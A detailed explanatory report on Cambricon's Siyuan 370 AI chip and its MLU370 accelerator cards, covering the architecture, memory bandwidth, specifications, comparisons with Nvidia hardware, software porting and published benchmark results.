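# The Cambricon Siyuan 370 chip and the MLU370 accelerator cards

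## How the Siyuan 370 is built

The Siyuan 370 (思元370) is a neural network chip that the Chinese company Cambricon announced in 2021. In its software and manuals, Cambricon calls the chip the MLU370. It consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package that connects them to a circuit board. Its memory is LPDDR5, a type first developed for phones. Customers normally get the chip on an accelerator card, a board with the chip at its centre, memory chips around it and a heat sink on top. Of the four boards available, the S4, X4 and X8 plug into the PCIe expansion slots of ordinary servers, and the M8 is a module for servers with a dedicated socket.

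Cambricon is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs chips and hires contractors to make them. According to its share prospectus, *2022年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2022), Cambricon writes the specification, designs and verifies the circuit, and hands over the finished layout. Contractors then make the wafers, package and test the chips, and assemble the cards. CITIC Securities' letter sponsoring the same share issue, *中信证券股份有限公司关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司2022年度向特定对象发行A股股票之上市保荐书* (2022), lists the main contractors as TSMC of Taiwan for wafers, and ASE and Amkor for packaging and testing. The brothers Chen Yunji and Chen Tianshi founded Cambricon in 2016, and it earned its first annual profit, 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million), in 2025 (Yicai, *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit*, 2026). On 30 June 2026 its market value briefly reached 1 trillion yuan, a first for Shanghai's technology-heavy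 Star Market (Yicai, *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit*, 2026).

The 370 is Cambricon's fourth chip for data centres. Cambricon's *关于中科寒武纪科技股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票申请文件的第二轮审核问询函的回复* (2022), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, gives the years in which each chip launched and first shipped in volume. The Siyuan 100 launched in 2018 and shipped in volume in 2019, the 270 launched and shipped in 2019, the 290 launched in 2020 and shipped in 2021, and the 370 launched in 2021 and shipped in 2022. The S4 and X4 cards are usually dated to November 2021 and the X8 to March 2022. These dates are consistent with the reply and with the report by Gao, of the news site ijiwei, on Cambricon's annual report of April 2022, which covers all three cards, but neither source confirms the months. The hardware was evidently well advanced before any launch, since Cambricon's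 *MLU370-M8 Intelligent Accelerating Card Product Manual* (2021) is dated 22 June 2021. In October 2025, the 370 was still the last chip in Cambricon's list of cloud chips (Cambricon, 2025).

In its reply to the exchange, Cambricon classes the 290 as a training chip, which adjusts a model's weights using large amounts of data, and the 370 as an inference chip, which runs a finished model. But in its M8 manual, the company advertises the 370-based module for both training and inference.

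### Two dies, one chip

A chiplet is a die designed to be packaged with others so that they work together as one chip. The main reason to use chiplets is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With a hypothetical one defect per 1,000 mm², about 45% of 800 mm² dies would work, compared with about 67% of 400 mm² dies. If the manufacturer tests the small dies before packaging and pairs only good ones, it uses about a third less wafer per working chip, ignoring packaging failures.

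A designer can also use the same die in several products and pay only once for the expensive step of preparing the design for manufacture. Biren, another Chinese chip designer, gave both reasons for its two-die BR100, which it showed at the Hot Chips conference in 2022. Wccftech reported Biren's claim that the split brought 20% better yield and 30% more performance than a single-die design. Biren also split the BR100 because, at 1,074 mm², it is too large for the machines that print circuits to expose as one die.

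Cambricon probably did not have that problem, judging by the 370's 39 billion transistors. BestHub's *How Cambricon’s AI Chip Roadmap Shapes the Future of Intelligent Computing* gives 390 billion, a mistranslation of the Chinese figure 390亿, in which 亿 means 100 million. Nvidia's A100, a chip of the same manufacturing generation, has 54.2 billion transistors on 828 mm², according to a table in *寒武纪の产品形态* by the online lecturer ZOMI (2023). At that density, 39 billion transistors would cover roughly 600 mm², or 300 mm² per die, whereas 390 billion would need nearly 6,000 mm², which rules out the larger figure. The 290 has 46 billion transistors, according to Kang (2021) in *Cambricon's first AI training chip starts mass production with TSMC's 7nm process*. A single-die 370 of about 600 mm² therefore looks feasible, and Cambricon presumably split the chip for cost and flexibility. That would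 match its prospectus, which credits multi-die packaging in general with lower cost, better yield and easier scaling.

Each die has its own share of the computing circuits, but both use one memory space. ZOMI (2023), in *寒武纪の MLU03芯片架构*, describes this as global "UMA" (unified, or uniform, memory access). A program on either die can read and write any address in the chip's memory, including memory wired to the other die, so programmers can treat the package as one processor. With two separate cards, they would have to divide the model between two memories and copy data across whenever one half needed a result from the other.

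The convenience depends on the link between the dies. If half of the memory is attached to each die and the software spreads data evenly, half of all reads and writes must cross from one die to the other. Cambricon's M8 manual gives a memory bandwidth of 307.2 GB/s, so the link would need to carry about 154 GB/s in total to avoid becoming a bottleneck. ZOMI says the link has low delay and high bandwidth but gives no figures. Biren reported 896 GB/s for its own die-to-die link, so 154 GB/s was well within reach of designers at the time.

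The 370 is often described as a "first", and BestHub calls it the "first chiplet-based AI chip" without saying whose first. The defensible reading is that it was Cambricon's first. In its prospectus, Cambricon says only that it has already used chiplet technology to package several dies together, and doesn't claim to have been the first to do so. Whether the 370 was China's first depends on the definition. Baidu's first Kunlun processor already shared its package with two stacks of memory on a slice of silicon, according to TechInsights' packaging analysis, *Baidu Kunlun1-T AI Processor*, so putting several dies in one package was not new for a Chinese AI chip. Under a narrower definition, which requires the computing part itself to be split over two dies, the 370 came before Biren's BR100, but one comparison is not enough to establish a national first.

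The evidence on the manufacturing process is better but still incomplete. A broker's report, *寒武纪（688256.SH）* (2023), states that the 370 uses a 7 nm process ("7 nm" names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any particular part), and Cambricon's prospectus describes a mature 7 nm design platform. ZOMI lists the X8's chips as TSMC 7 nm. TrendForce (2025) and Kang both place the 290 at TSMC, and CITIC Securities named TSMC as the main wafer supplier in the year the 370 began to ship in volume. CITIC did not match foundries to chips, so TSMC's role in the 370 remains an inference from several sources that agree. The inference applies to the original production, before Cambricon lost access to foreign foundries.

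### Inside MLUarch03

The computing circuits follow a design that Cambricon calls MLUarch03. At an investor meeting on 1 September 2021, the company presented it as the fourth generation of its micro-architecture, the arrangement of circuits that carries out instructions (FINET, 2021). The design came with a new instruction set, MLUv03. Cambricon told the investors that it had improved the computing units, the handling of many cores and the energy efficiency of memory access, among other things.

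The most detailed account of the chip's internals comes from ZOMI's lecture slides, which are teaching material and not a specification. The basic block is a cluster of four compute cores and one memory core, and products differ in how many clusters they have. Each die appears to have six clusters, a figure inferred from ZOMI's count of 96 cores for the X8 card. The X8 carries two Siyuan 370 chips, with four dies in total, which makes 24 cores per die. Since 24 is not divisible by five, the count must exclude the memory cores, and 24 compute cores make six clusters. The specification table in Cambricon's M8 manual has no core count to check this against. Chip companies also commonly disable a few cores so that they can sell dies with small defects. If that was done here, each die would physically contain more than six clusters.

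The second part of ZOMI's *寒武纪の MLU03芯片架构* describes two working memories in each compute core. The neuron RAM (768 KB) holds inputs and intermediate results, and the weight RAM (1,024 KB) holds the weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. A separate 64 KB instruction cache can hold 1,024 instructions of 512 bits each. The memory core manages another 4 MB of RAM shared by the whole cluster and exchanges data with other clusters. Excluding the caches, each cluster has 11 MB of memory, and the whole chip has 132 MB if the count of six is right.

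Inside a compute core, a control unit reads the instructions, decodes them and sends them to three queues:

- The XFU queue takes operations on vectors and on tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up a neural network's data.
- The DMA queue (direct memory access) moves data between memories.
- The ALU queue does arithmetic and logic on single numbers, such as loop counters.

An earlier slide in the same deck shows four queues, with five units under them. Three seems the better count because it comes from the slide on the instruction pipeline and the five units fit easily into three queues.

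A matrix multiplication uses all of this. Suppose that a layer of a network multiplies 256 rows of input values by a matrix of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, all in INT8, a format of one byte per number. The weights then fill one core's weight RAM exactly, and the inputs take up a third of its neuron RAM. The steps are roughly these:

1. The memory core fetches the inputs and weights from the LPDDR5 into shared RAM. (A compute core can also fetch them directly.)
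2. Instructions in the DMA queue copy the inputs into neuron RAM and the weights into weight RAM, converting the number format on the way if necessary.
3. An instruction in the XFU queue starts the tensor unit, which takes one operand from each memory, multiplies them and writes the result to either memory, depending on what comes next.
4. The vector unit works through the result in neuron RAM, for example setting negative values to zero.
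5. The DMA queue moves the finished block out again.

Real programs overlap these steps by cutting the matrices into smaller blocks and loading the next block while the tensor unit works on the current one. The DMA queue helps by running up to two transfers at once. The memory core can also broadcast data, so if four compute cores hold different weights but need the same inputs, one read from the LPDDR5 supplies all four.

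This arrangement is designed to reuse data. In the example, the chip loads each weight from external memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications.

### LPDDR5 in place of HBM

Reuse matters a good deal on this chip, because its external memory is slow for an AI processor. The 290 has 32 GB of HBM2, a generation of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies and mounting the stack right next to the processor. For the 370 Cambricon went over to LPDDR5. In the M8 manual Cambricon gives the memory interface as 384 bits wide and the bandwidth as 307.2 GB/s. From those two figures the speed of each data pin follows, and it is 6.4 gigabits per second, the top rate of the LPDDR5 standard:

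384 bits × 6.4 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 307.2 GB/s

HBM reaches higher total bandwidth with slower pins because it has many more of them. According to TechInsights, Baidu's Kunlun gets 512 GB/s from two 8 GB HBM2 stacks, or 256 GB/s from each. An HBM2 stack has 1,024 data pins, so each pin runs at only 2 gigabits per second. The whole LPDDR5 interface in the M8 manual has about as much bandwidth as 1.2 of these stacks. The 290's 32 GB would take four stacks of this size, which would deliver 1,024 GB/s at Kunlun's speed. That is an estimate, not a Cambricon figure, but it suggests that the 370 has roughly two thirds less bandwidth than its predecessor.

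Using LPDDR5 instead of HBM most likely made the product cheaper. An HBM stack connects to the processor through thousands of fine wires, too many for an ordinary package, so Kunlun needs a silicon interposer, an extra layer of silicon under the dies, to carry them. LPDDR5 chips need no interposer and can sit on the circuit board. Capacity did not suffer, since the X8 and the M8 have 48 GB each. This was a reasonable trade, at least in 2021, for a chip that Cambricon meant mainly for inference. Image recognition, a typical job for such a chip then, applies the same weights repeatedly across a picture, so the on-chip memories can handle much of the memory traffic.

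Large language models are a harder case because, to produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read practically every weight in the model and uses each about once. A model with 7 billion parameters in FP16, a format of two bytes per number, takes up 14 GB. Reading that much at 307.2 GB/s takes about 46 milliseconds, which limits output to about 22 tokens per second, however fast the compute cores are. At the bandwidth estimated for the 290, the limit would be about 73. An operator can recover much of the lost throughput by serving many users in one batch, because each weight read is then used for all of them, but no single user gets an answer faster.

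## What Cambricon's specifications claim

The limit of 22 tokens per second applies to one Siyuan 370, but the four boards differ in number of chips and in memory and power per chip. The table lists their specifications. Asterisks mark inferences or unconfirmed values, and dashes mark values missing from the sources named below.

| | S4 | X4 | X8 | M8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siyuan 370 packages | 1* | 1* | 2 | 1* |
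| INT8 peak (TOPS) | 192 | 256 | 256 | – |
| FP16 peak (TFLOPS) | 72 | 96 | 96 | – |
| FP32 peak (TFLOPS) | 18 | 24 | 24 | – |
| Memory | 24 GB | 24 GB* | 48 GB | 48 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 307.2* | 307.2* | 614.4* | 307.2 |
| Maximum power | 75 W | 150 W* | 250 W | 300 W |
| Form | PCIe card | PCIe card | PCIe card, two slots wide | server module (OAM) |
| MLU-Link (GB/s) | – | – | 200 | 200 |

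TOPS means trillions of integer operations per second, and TFLOPS means trillions of floating-point operations per second. FP32 is a four-byte number format common in training. All the rates are theoretical peaks, reached only if every arithmetic circuit is busy in every clock cycle. MLU-Link connects Cambricon's chips directly to each other.

The brokerage report *乘大模型之风，AI 芯片元老寒武纪再度起航* (缪 and 刘, 2024) reproduces the peak speeds of the three PCIe cards from Cambricon's website. CTyun's *PCH1型云主机*, a product page of China Telecom's cloud service, lists the same INT8 and FP16 peaks for the S4 and confirms its 24 GB of memory. The S4's 75 W power figure comes from *Research on Intra-Chip Fusion Deployment and Optimization of Embodied Intelligence Business Operator* (2026), a paper on computing for robots. These figures look like copies of Cambricon's specification, so their agreement isn't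 evidence of real speed. The X8's memory, power and link speed come from ZOMI, and the M8 column comes from Cambricon's manual. The X4 is usually listed at 150 W, but neither 缪 and 刘 nor ZOMI confirms this.

The memory bandwidths of the PCIe cards can be derived from that of the older Siyuan 270. 缪 and 刘 put the 370's bandwidth at three times the 270's, which Cambricon lists as 102.4 GB/s in its manual for a family of 270 cards. Three times that is 307.2 GB/s, the figure in the M8 manual. The X8 has two chips, each with its own memory, which would give it 614.4 GB/s.

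In every format, the S4 has three quarters of the X4's peak. A lower clock speed would explain this. ZOMI's core count for the X8 works out at 48 compute cores per chip, and the M8's clock runs at 1.3 GHz. If each core can do 2,048 INT8 multiplications and additions per cycle (a guess, but designers favour powers of two), the peak is:

48 cores × 2,048 × 2 operations × 1.3 GHz = 255.6 TOPS

At 1 GHz the same circuits would reach 197 TOPS, close to the S4's 192. Cambricon had a good reason to slow the S4 down, since 75 W is the most a PCIe slot supplies without an extra cable. However, *寒武纪（688256）*, another brokerage report (方 and 董, 2025), notes on its chart of Cambricon's cloud products that the peaks assume 1 GHz. If that holds for all the 370 cards, the S4 more likely has a quarter of its cores disabled.

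### Two chips with the peak of one

The X8 has two chips and the X4 has one, yet their peak compute speeds are identical. It would make little sense for the X8's second chip to contribute only its memory while its cores sit idle, because MLU-Link is too slow. The first chip would have to read that memory over a link that carries at most 100 GB/s in one direction, about a third of the second chip's own bandwidth to it, so the card can use its full memory bandwidth only if both chips compute.

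Either 256 TOPS is the total for the card, with each chip contributing 128, or Cambricon listed a per-chip figure and the card's peak is 512 TOPS. The first reading is more likely, because a short product description on ZOMI's slide lists 24 TFLOPS in FP32 and 256 TOPS in INT8 for the dual-chip card as a whole, and Cambricon had little reason to advertise only half of the card's performance.

The power ratings are the main argument for the second reading. If an S4 can reach 192 TOPS on 75 W, two chips at 128 TOPS each should not need 250 W. But a power rating is a limit, and a chip under heavy load can slow down to stay within it. The S4 may therefore run well below its peak in sustained work, while the X8 has enough power to maintain its peak. A measured rate clearly above 256 TOPS in INT8, or 96 TFLOPS in FP16, on a single X8 would disprove the first reading.

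If the first reading is right, the second chip still improves the balance between computing and memory. To run at peak speed, an X4 has to do about 312 FP16 operations for every byte it reads from memory. The X8 needs about 156, so it can keep its cores busy on a wider range of networks.

### The M8's missing bandwidth

Cambricon lists the M8 with as much memory as the X8 but only the bandwidth of one chip. Either the card has one chip with twice the usual memory, or it has two chips and Cambricon gave the total memory but the bandwidth per chip.

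The manual lists the registers, or status values, that a server can read from the module, and these suggest that the module contains one chip. There is one register for chip temperature, one for the load on the compute cores and six for the load on the memory. Six 64-bit channels make up the whole 384-bit interface, which leaves none for a second chip. Each channel would hold 8 GB, which was not unusual for LPDDR5, since many high-end phones in 2021 had that much on a 64-bit interface.

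The list is imperfect evidence because Cambricon seems to have adapted it from an older product. One entry is for the maximum temperature of HBM, which the M8 does not use. Still, the six memory entries look specific to the 370. Entries one to four share one register, and five and six are in another, as if Cambricon had added the last two to a list made for a chip with four memory stacks.

The M8's 300 W rating is harder to explain if the card has a single chip, because the X8 runs two on 250 W. The difference is less strange if the X8's chips run at half speed, since power rises faster than clock speed. The M8 still probably has one chip, and 307.2 GB/s is the bandwidth of one package in either case. The number of chips matters to a buyer because a one-chip M8 can hold as large a model as an X8 but reads it only half as fast.

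Cambricon gives no peak performance in the M8 manual. 方 and 董 also leave the computing power blank for the Xuansi 1001, a Cambricon server with four M8s. A single chip at 1.3 GHz would presumably match the X4's 256 TOPS.

### What MLU-Link adds

A large model often has to be spread over several chips, which must then exchange intermediate results. The M8 has four MLU-Link ports with four lanes each, and each lane carries up to 50 gigabits per second in each direction:

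4 ports × 4 lanes × 50 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 100 GB/s

MLU-Link's advertised bandwidth of 200 GB/s is the total for both directions. A 16-lane PCIe 4.0 slot offers about 64 GB/s counted the same way, which explains the claim, repeated by 缪 and 刘, that MLU-Link has 3.1 times the bandwidth of PCIe.

On the X8, MLU-Link connects the two chips on the card, and a bridge board can join four cards into a group of eight chips. 缪 and 刘 describe the eight as fully interconnected. If each chip has four ports, as on the M8, it can connect directly to at most four of the other seven, so some data must pass through a third chip. 缪 and 刘 also give a bandwidth of 200 GB/s for each chip and the same figure for each card. Both figures can be correct if every chip uses half its ports to reach the other chip on its card.

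For larger groups, the M8 also supports RoCE v2, which moves data directly between the memories of different machines over Ethernet. It runs at 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s, an eighth of MLU-Link's speed in one direction. Programmers therefore have good reason to keep the most frequent exchanges between chips connected by MLU-Link.

### The "350 W RTX GPU"

Peak figures do not measure how well software can use the hardware. 方 and 董 write that, in tests with Cambricon's NeuWare software, a single X8 performed about as well as a "mainstream 350W RTX GPU" on four common deep learning networks. RTX is Nvidia's brand for gaming and workstation graphics cards, which are a different product line from its data-centre accelerators.

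方 and 董 do not name the GPU or the four networks. They also omit the number format, the batch size (how many inputs the card handles at once) and whether the test measured training or inference. Each of these can change the result. For instance, a small batch can leave much of a large GPU idle and make a slower card appear just as fast.

Nvidia had at least two 350 W candidates on the market in early 2022, the GeForce RTX 3090 and the RTX 3080 Ti. The 3090 has an FP32 peak of about 36 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 936 GB/s. The X8 has about a third less of both but twice the memory, at 48 GB. A tie with the 3090 would be a good result for Cambricon. It would mean either that the X8 ran closer to its peak speed than the 3090 did or that the test used a format in which the gap is smaller.

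It would also mean 1.4 times as much work per watt, if both cards drew their rated power. But without details of the test, nobody can repeat it or tell how far the result applies to other networks. A single-card result also doesn't show how well several X8s work together, which matters most in training.

### Against the A100

Nvidia's A100 is a more demanding comparison because it is a data-centre chip. ZOMI puts the 80 GB version's peaks at 624 TOPS in INT8 and 312 TFLOPS in FP16, and 缪 and 刘 give its memory bandwidth as 2,039 GB/s. The X8 has 41% of the A100's INT8 peak, 31% of its FP16 peak and 30% of its bandwidth. The X8's links to other chips have a capacity of 200 GB/s, against 600 GB/s for the A100, and its power limit is 250 W against 400 W. Per watt, the A100's FP16 peak is about twice the X8's.

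The X8 is ahead of the A100 only in FP32, with 24 TFLOPS against 19.5. This lead matters less for neural networks, because the A100 can do their FP32 matrix multiplications in TF32, a shortened format, at up to 156 TFLOPS.

For a language model with a single user, memory bandwidth matters most. The X8 must read the 14 GB model from the previous section for each token, which takes 23 milliseconds at 614.4 GB/s, so it can produce at most 44 tokens per second. An A100 needs about 7 milliseconds and can reach 146 tokens per second. The arithmetic adds little time, since each token takes two operations per weight, or 14 billion in total, which the X8 could finish in 0.15 milliseconds at its peak.

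The X8 reaches 44 only if both of its chips read at the same time, so the software has to split every layer of the model between them. If it instead puts the first half of the layers on one chip and the second half on the other, each token passes through the chips in turn, so only one chip's memory is active at a time and the limit falls back to 22. Splitting every layer requires the chips to exchange results within each layer. A typical 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers exchanges only roughly half a megabyte per token, which takes about 5 microseconds at MLU-Link's full speed. But the data moves in about 64 separate exchanges, and the delays in starting them can add up to far more than the transfer time.

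Real programs also fall short of a chip's full memory bandwidth. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports bandwidth measurements for attention, the step in which a language model uses earlier text. When memory was the bottleneck, software from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 89.6% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's H800, and Huawei's software used 84.1% on an Ascend 910 die. If Cambricon's software used the same share of the X8's bandwidth for the whole model, the card would produce 37 to 39 tokens per second.

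Serving more users at once shifts the bottleneck from reading memory to computing. The X8 would need a batch of about 156 users before arithmetic took as long as reading the weights, and the A100 about 153. Because these batch sizes are similar, the A100 stays roughly three times as fast with batching. The X8 would also run out of memory sooner. Besides the weights, the card has to store intermediate results for each user's text so far. In Meta's Llama 2 7B these take about half a megabyte per token, so the X8's remaining 34 GB would hold about 415 tokens for each of 156 users. An A100 with 153 users would have room for about twice as many tokens per user.

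### Why images suit the card better

Image recognition puts far less load on memory. ResNet-50, a widely used image classification network, has about 26 million weights and does about 4 billion multiplications per picture, so it uses each weight about 160 times on average.

In INT8 the weights occupy 26 MB, which one Siyuan 370 can read in about 0.08 milliseconds. At its peak of 256 TOPS, the chip would need 0.03 milliseconds of computing per picture, so with a batch of three pictures, computing takes longer than reading the weights. A server that analyses many camera feeds can easily fill such a batch. For the language model in FP16, the chip would need more than 300 users before computing took longer than reading the weights.

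The chip may not have to reread the weights for each batch. Its 48 compute cores each have 1 MB of weight memory, enough in total to hold ResNet-50's weights if the software spreads them across the cores. The chip still has to move images and intermediate results, so no real program will reach the theoretical rate.

For this kind of work, peak INT8 throughput is a better guide than memory bandwidth. The X8 trails the A100 by 59% in peak INT8 throughput, compared with 70% in bandwidth. The small S4 is more efficient than the A100 on paper, with about 2.6 INT8 TOPS per watt against 1.6, provided that it can hold its peak within 75 W.

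## What outside tests and software ports show

Confirming whether the S4 holds its peak within 75 W requires measurement, and few people outside Cambricon have published measurements of any MLU370 card. Most of the outside evidence is about software, mainly which models people have got to run on the cards and how much work it took.

### The layers of NeuWare

A neural network runs as a series of operators, such as matrix multiplications, and each operator needs a program written for the chip, called a kernel. Many existing kernels are in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and don't run on Cambricon's chips. Cambricon therefore supplies its own software, NeuWare. OneFlow (2023), a Chinese deep learning framework with an extension for the MLU370 series, requires four parts of it:

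- The driver gives the operating system access to the card.
- CNToolkit contains the compiler and other tools for BANG C, Cambricon's version of the C language for writing kernels.
- CNNL is a library of ready-made operators, the counterpart of Nvidia's cuDNN.
- CNCL moves data between cards that work on the same model.

Most researchers never work with these layers directly, because they write their models in PyTorch, a framework that calls the operators for them. Cambricon connects PyTorch to the MLU370 cards with a plug-in, *CATCH*, for both training and inference. The plug-in can run a model one layer at a time or fuse operators into larger units to reduce memory accesses. Cambricon also offers MagicMind, which converts finished models into files optimised for the chip.

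CATCH includes patches to PyTorch's own code, so Cambricon has to adapt it to new PyTorch versions, and users may have to wait. The lag was severe on the older Siyuan 270. *Yolov5 pytorch mlu移植教程* (2023), a guide on Cambricon's forum, explains how to convert an image recognition model from PyTorch 1.8 to 1.3, because the older version could not open the newer file. The lag looks smaller on the 370. A user in *【工具篇】MLU370-M8部署langchain-chatchat大模型+RAG!* combined PyTorch 1.13.1 with a January 2024 version of the Transformers library, released ten months after PyTorch 2.0.

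### Moving a PyTorch program

An ordinary PyTorch program needs few changes, because its code is mostly mathematics and the device is named separately. *ChatGLM-6B如何推理在MLU370*, a blog post about running a Chinese chatbot with 6 billion parameters, includes a report from an automatic conversion that added a line to load the plug-in and replaced "cuda" with "mlu" wherever the code set the device.

The blogger ran the chatbot on an M8 and described it as fast and free of stutter, but didn't report its speed in tokens per second. The weights take up about 12.4 GB in FP16, so the M8's memory bandwidth limits output to about 25 tokens per second. That is several times faster than most people read, so the chatbot could seem fast even at less than half that speed. The status screen showed the M8 as one device with all 48 GB of memory, which is consistent with the module having a single chip.

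Larger applications also need converted libraries. The user with PyTorch 1.13.1 ran Cambricon's conversion script on a program that uses a language model to answer questions about documents, and on the Transformers library it depends on. Users who do this probably have to convert the code again after each update.

Other developers have tried to hide the differences between chips. DeepLink's *多训练芯片通用框架(ditorch)* describes a layer over PyTorch that a program loads with one extra line, and the same code should then run on chips from several makers. LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language models, has a setting for Cambricon's accelerators. To use more than one accelerator, the operator must first manually start Ray, which coordinates work across devices.

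### When an operator is missing

These methods fail if a model needs an operator that Cambricon's library lacks, or brings its own CUDA kernels. The quickest fix to set up is running the operator on the server's CPU, which DeepLink has a tool for, but execution can be very slow. DeepLink's sample log, recorded on a Huawei chip, includes a layer that multiplies 16,384 rows of 2,048 values by a 2,048 × 4,096 weight matrix, all in a two-byte format. The X4 would take about 3 milliseconds for this at its FP16 peak. Moving the data to the CPU and back over a 16-lane PCIe 4.0 slot would take about 7 milliseconds, and a CPU that sustains 1 TFLOPS would need another 275 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Using the CPU therefore makes most sense for small operators and for tracking down errors.

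The alternative is to write the operator in BANG C, for which Cambricon's *MLU-OPS* provides sample code. This requires a different way of thinking from CUDA, where a programmer typically writes what one thread does with one element and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. In BANG C, the programmer copies a block of data into a core's neuron RAM and weight RAM, then issues instructions that each process a whole block.

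*QiMeng-Xpiler* (2025) offers the best evidence of how hard the change from CUDA to BANG C is. It describes an automatic translator tested on 168 cases, made up of 21 common operators in eight sizes each. A language model rewrites the kernel in small steps. If the result fails a test, the software locates the faulty lines and a constraint solver works out the correct loop limits and memory positions. All of the translator's CUDA-to-BANG C output compiled, and 91.7% gave correct results. OpenAI's 2024 model o1, working alone, got none right without examples and 48.2% with them. It got 82.7% right without examples when translating CUDA into HIP, AMD's very similar language. The paper attributes the weaker BANG C results to the different programming style and the small amount of BANG C code in the models' training data.

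The researchers also timed human programmers on deformable attention, an operator of roughly 200 lines with many nested loops and conditions. An experienced programmer needed about six days to write it for Cambricon's chip and about one day for an Nvidia GPU. A junior programmer needed 30 days for the Cambricon chip and three for the GPU. The translator failed on this operator, but its draft was close enough for the experienced programmer to correct in half an hour. The job took five hours in total, including 4.5 hours of machine time, and the result ran at 69% of the speed of the handwritten version. The sixfold difference in effort is only a rough guide, because the test involved four programmers and one unusually hard operator. The researchers identify their hardware only as a "Cambricon MLU", so it may not have been a 370.

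AI agents that run and revise their own code have probably reduced this effort since. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent Claude Code wrote correct kernels for 87% of 210 operators on an Nvidia A100. Agents can do much worse on other chips. AutoKernel got 87% of a smaller set right on Nvidia's hardware but only 25% on that of Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese chip company. Cambricon is not among the four platforms the benchmark names, though two others are anonymous for commercial reasons. The kernels were also written in Triton, a language meant to work across chips, so the results are only weak evidence of how well agents would write BANG C.

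### A robot's computer on the S4

*Research on Intra-Chip Fusion Deployment and Optimization of Embodied Intelligence Business Operator* gives actual times for a named card, the MLU370-S4. The researchers come from Beijing Information Science and Technology University, ShanghaiTech University, the Hangzhou Institute for Advanced Study and the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None lists Cambricon as an affiliation, although the Chen brothers worked at the Institute of Computing Technology before they founded the company. The researchers wanted to build a fast robot computer from Chinese parts, and they also mention tracking targets with drones and observing the Earth from space.

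Researchers paired the MLU370-S4 with a Phytium FT-2000/4, a four-core Arm processor, and moved three tasks from the processor to the card. The first removes motion blur from a camera image. The second identifies what the image shows, using a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and compares them. The third calculates joint movements for a robot with a hundred degrees of freedom, using an operator they wrote in BANG C.

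| Task | Phytium CPU | MLU370-S4 | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blur | about 250 ms | about 70 ms | 3.65 times |
| Recognition, INT8 | 128.6 ms | 3.8 ms | 33 times |
| Recognition, INT8 and FP16 | 128.6 ms | 4.5 ms | 28 times |
| Robot control | 126.8 ms | 8.3 ms | 15.28 times |

The comparison favors the card because a four-core processor working serially is a weak baseline. The researchers also made the vision network smaller. They kept 8 of the 12 attention heads in each layer, cut the vector for each patch from 768 numbers to 512, and converted most of the network to INT8. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points to 75.8%, or by 0.7 points with the mixed formats. The 33-fold speed-up may therefore come partly from the lighter network. Other groups would struggle to reproduce the control result because the section on BANG C operators mostly repeats the steps for converting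 the vision network.

The researchers report 18.7 milliseconds per frame for the whole process, from captured image to robot command. This is hard to reconcile with their times for the three separate tasks, which add up to about 82 milliseconds. Working on several frames at once can raise the frame rate, but each frame still has to pass through all three tasks, and the slowest task would limit the system to about 14 frames per second.

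One possible explanation is that the full test used smaller images. The researchers report that data transfer took 0.3% of the total time, or about 56 microseconds. Their PCIe 3.0 connection can move at most 0.9 MB in that time, but an uncompressed frame from the GOPRO dataset, which they used for the blur test, is about 2.8 MB. They do not mention changing the image size, so this is a guess. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the times for individual tasks are safer to use than the 18.7 milliseconds.

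The same doubt affects the comparison with Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots. The researchers found their system 2.89 times as fast as a Jetson AGX Xavier, which dates from 2018, and about 1.35 times as fast as the newer Jetson Orin Nano. But they did not report power use or explain how they tuned the software on the Jetsons. Nvidia rates the Xavier at up to 30 W and the original Orin Nano at up to 15 W, while the S4 is rated at 75 W, not counting the Phytium processor. At those ratings, the S4 would do slightly more work per watt than the Xavier but only about a quarter as much as the Orin Nano, which would be a serious drawback on a drone.

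The recognition task also allows a rough comparison with the S4's advertised peak. The standard version of this vision transformer needs about 35 billion operations per image. At 3.8 milliseconds per image, that is about 9 TOPS, or 5% of the advertised 192. The smaller version needs a little under half as many operations, which lowers the figure to about 2%. These times are for single images, so they don't measure the card's best speed, but they do show that the peak is of little use to a buyer estimating response time.

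The researchers report that the card's computing units were 82.6% utilised when all three tasks ran together, but they do not define utilisation. Monitoring software usually counts a core as busy whenever it has a program to run, even if the core is waiting for data, so the figure does not mean that the S4 reached 82.6% of its peak performance.

### Models that run, at unknown speed

DeepLink also publishes a list of language models that developers can train through its software, with a column for the MLU370. The list covers these models:

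- Llama 2 in its 7B and 70B versions, and Llama 3 70B
- InternLM2 with 7, 20 and 100 billion parameters
- Qwen2-7B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B
- InternVL 1.5, which handles images as well as text

Each of these families has eight ticks for nine chip columns. Two Huawei chips may share a tick, but another chip could be the one without a tick, so support for the MLU370 is likely but not certain. Two larger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, each have one tick and a note that work is still in progress.

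A tick means only that a model can run on the chip, not how fast it runs or how many cards it needs. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.1 TB. That would fill at least 24 X8 cards before any intermediate results are stored. OneFlow's list of models for the MLU370 is shorter, with only ResNet-50 and GPT-2, and gives no speeds either.

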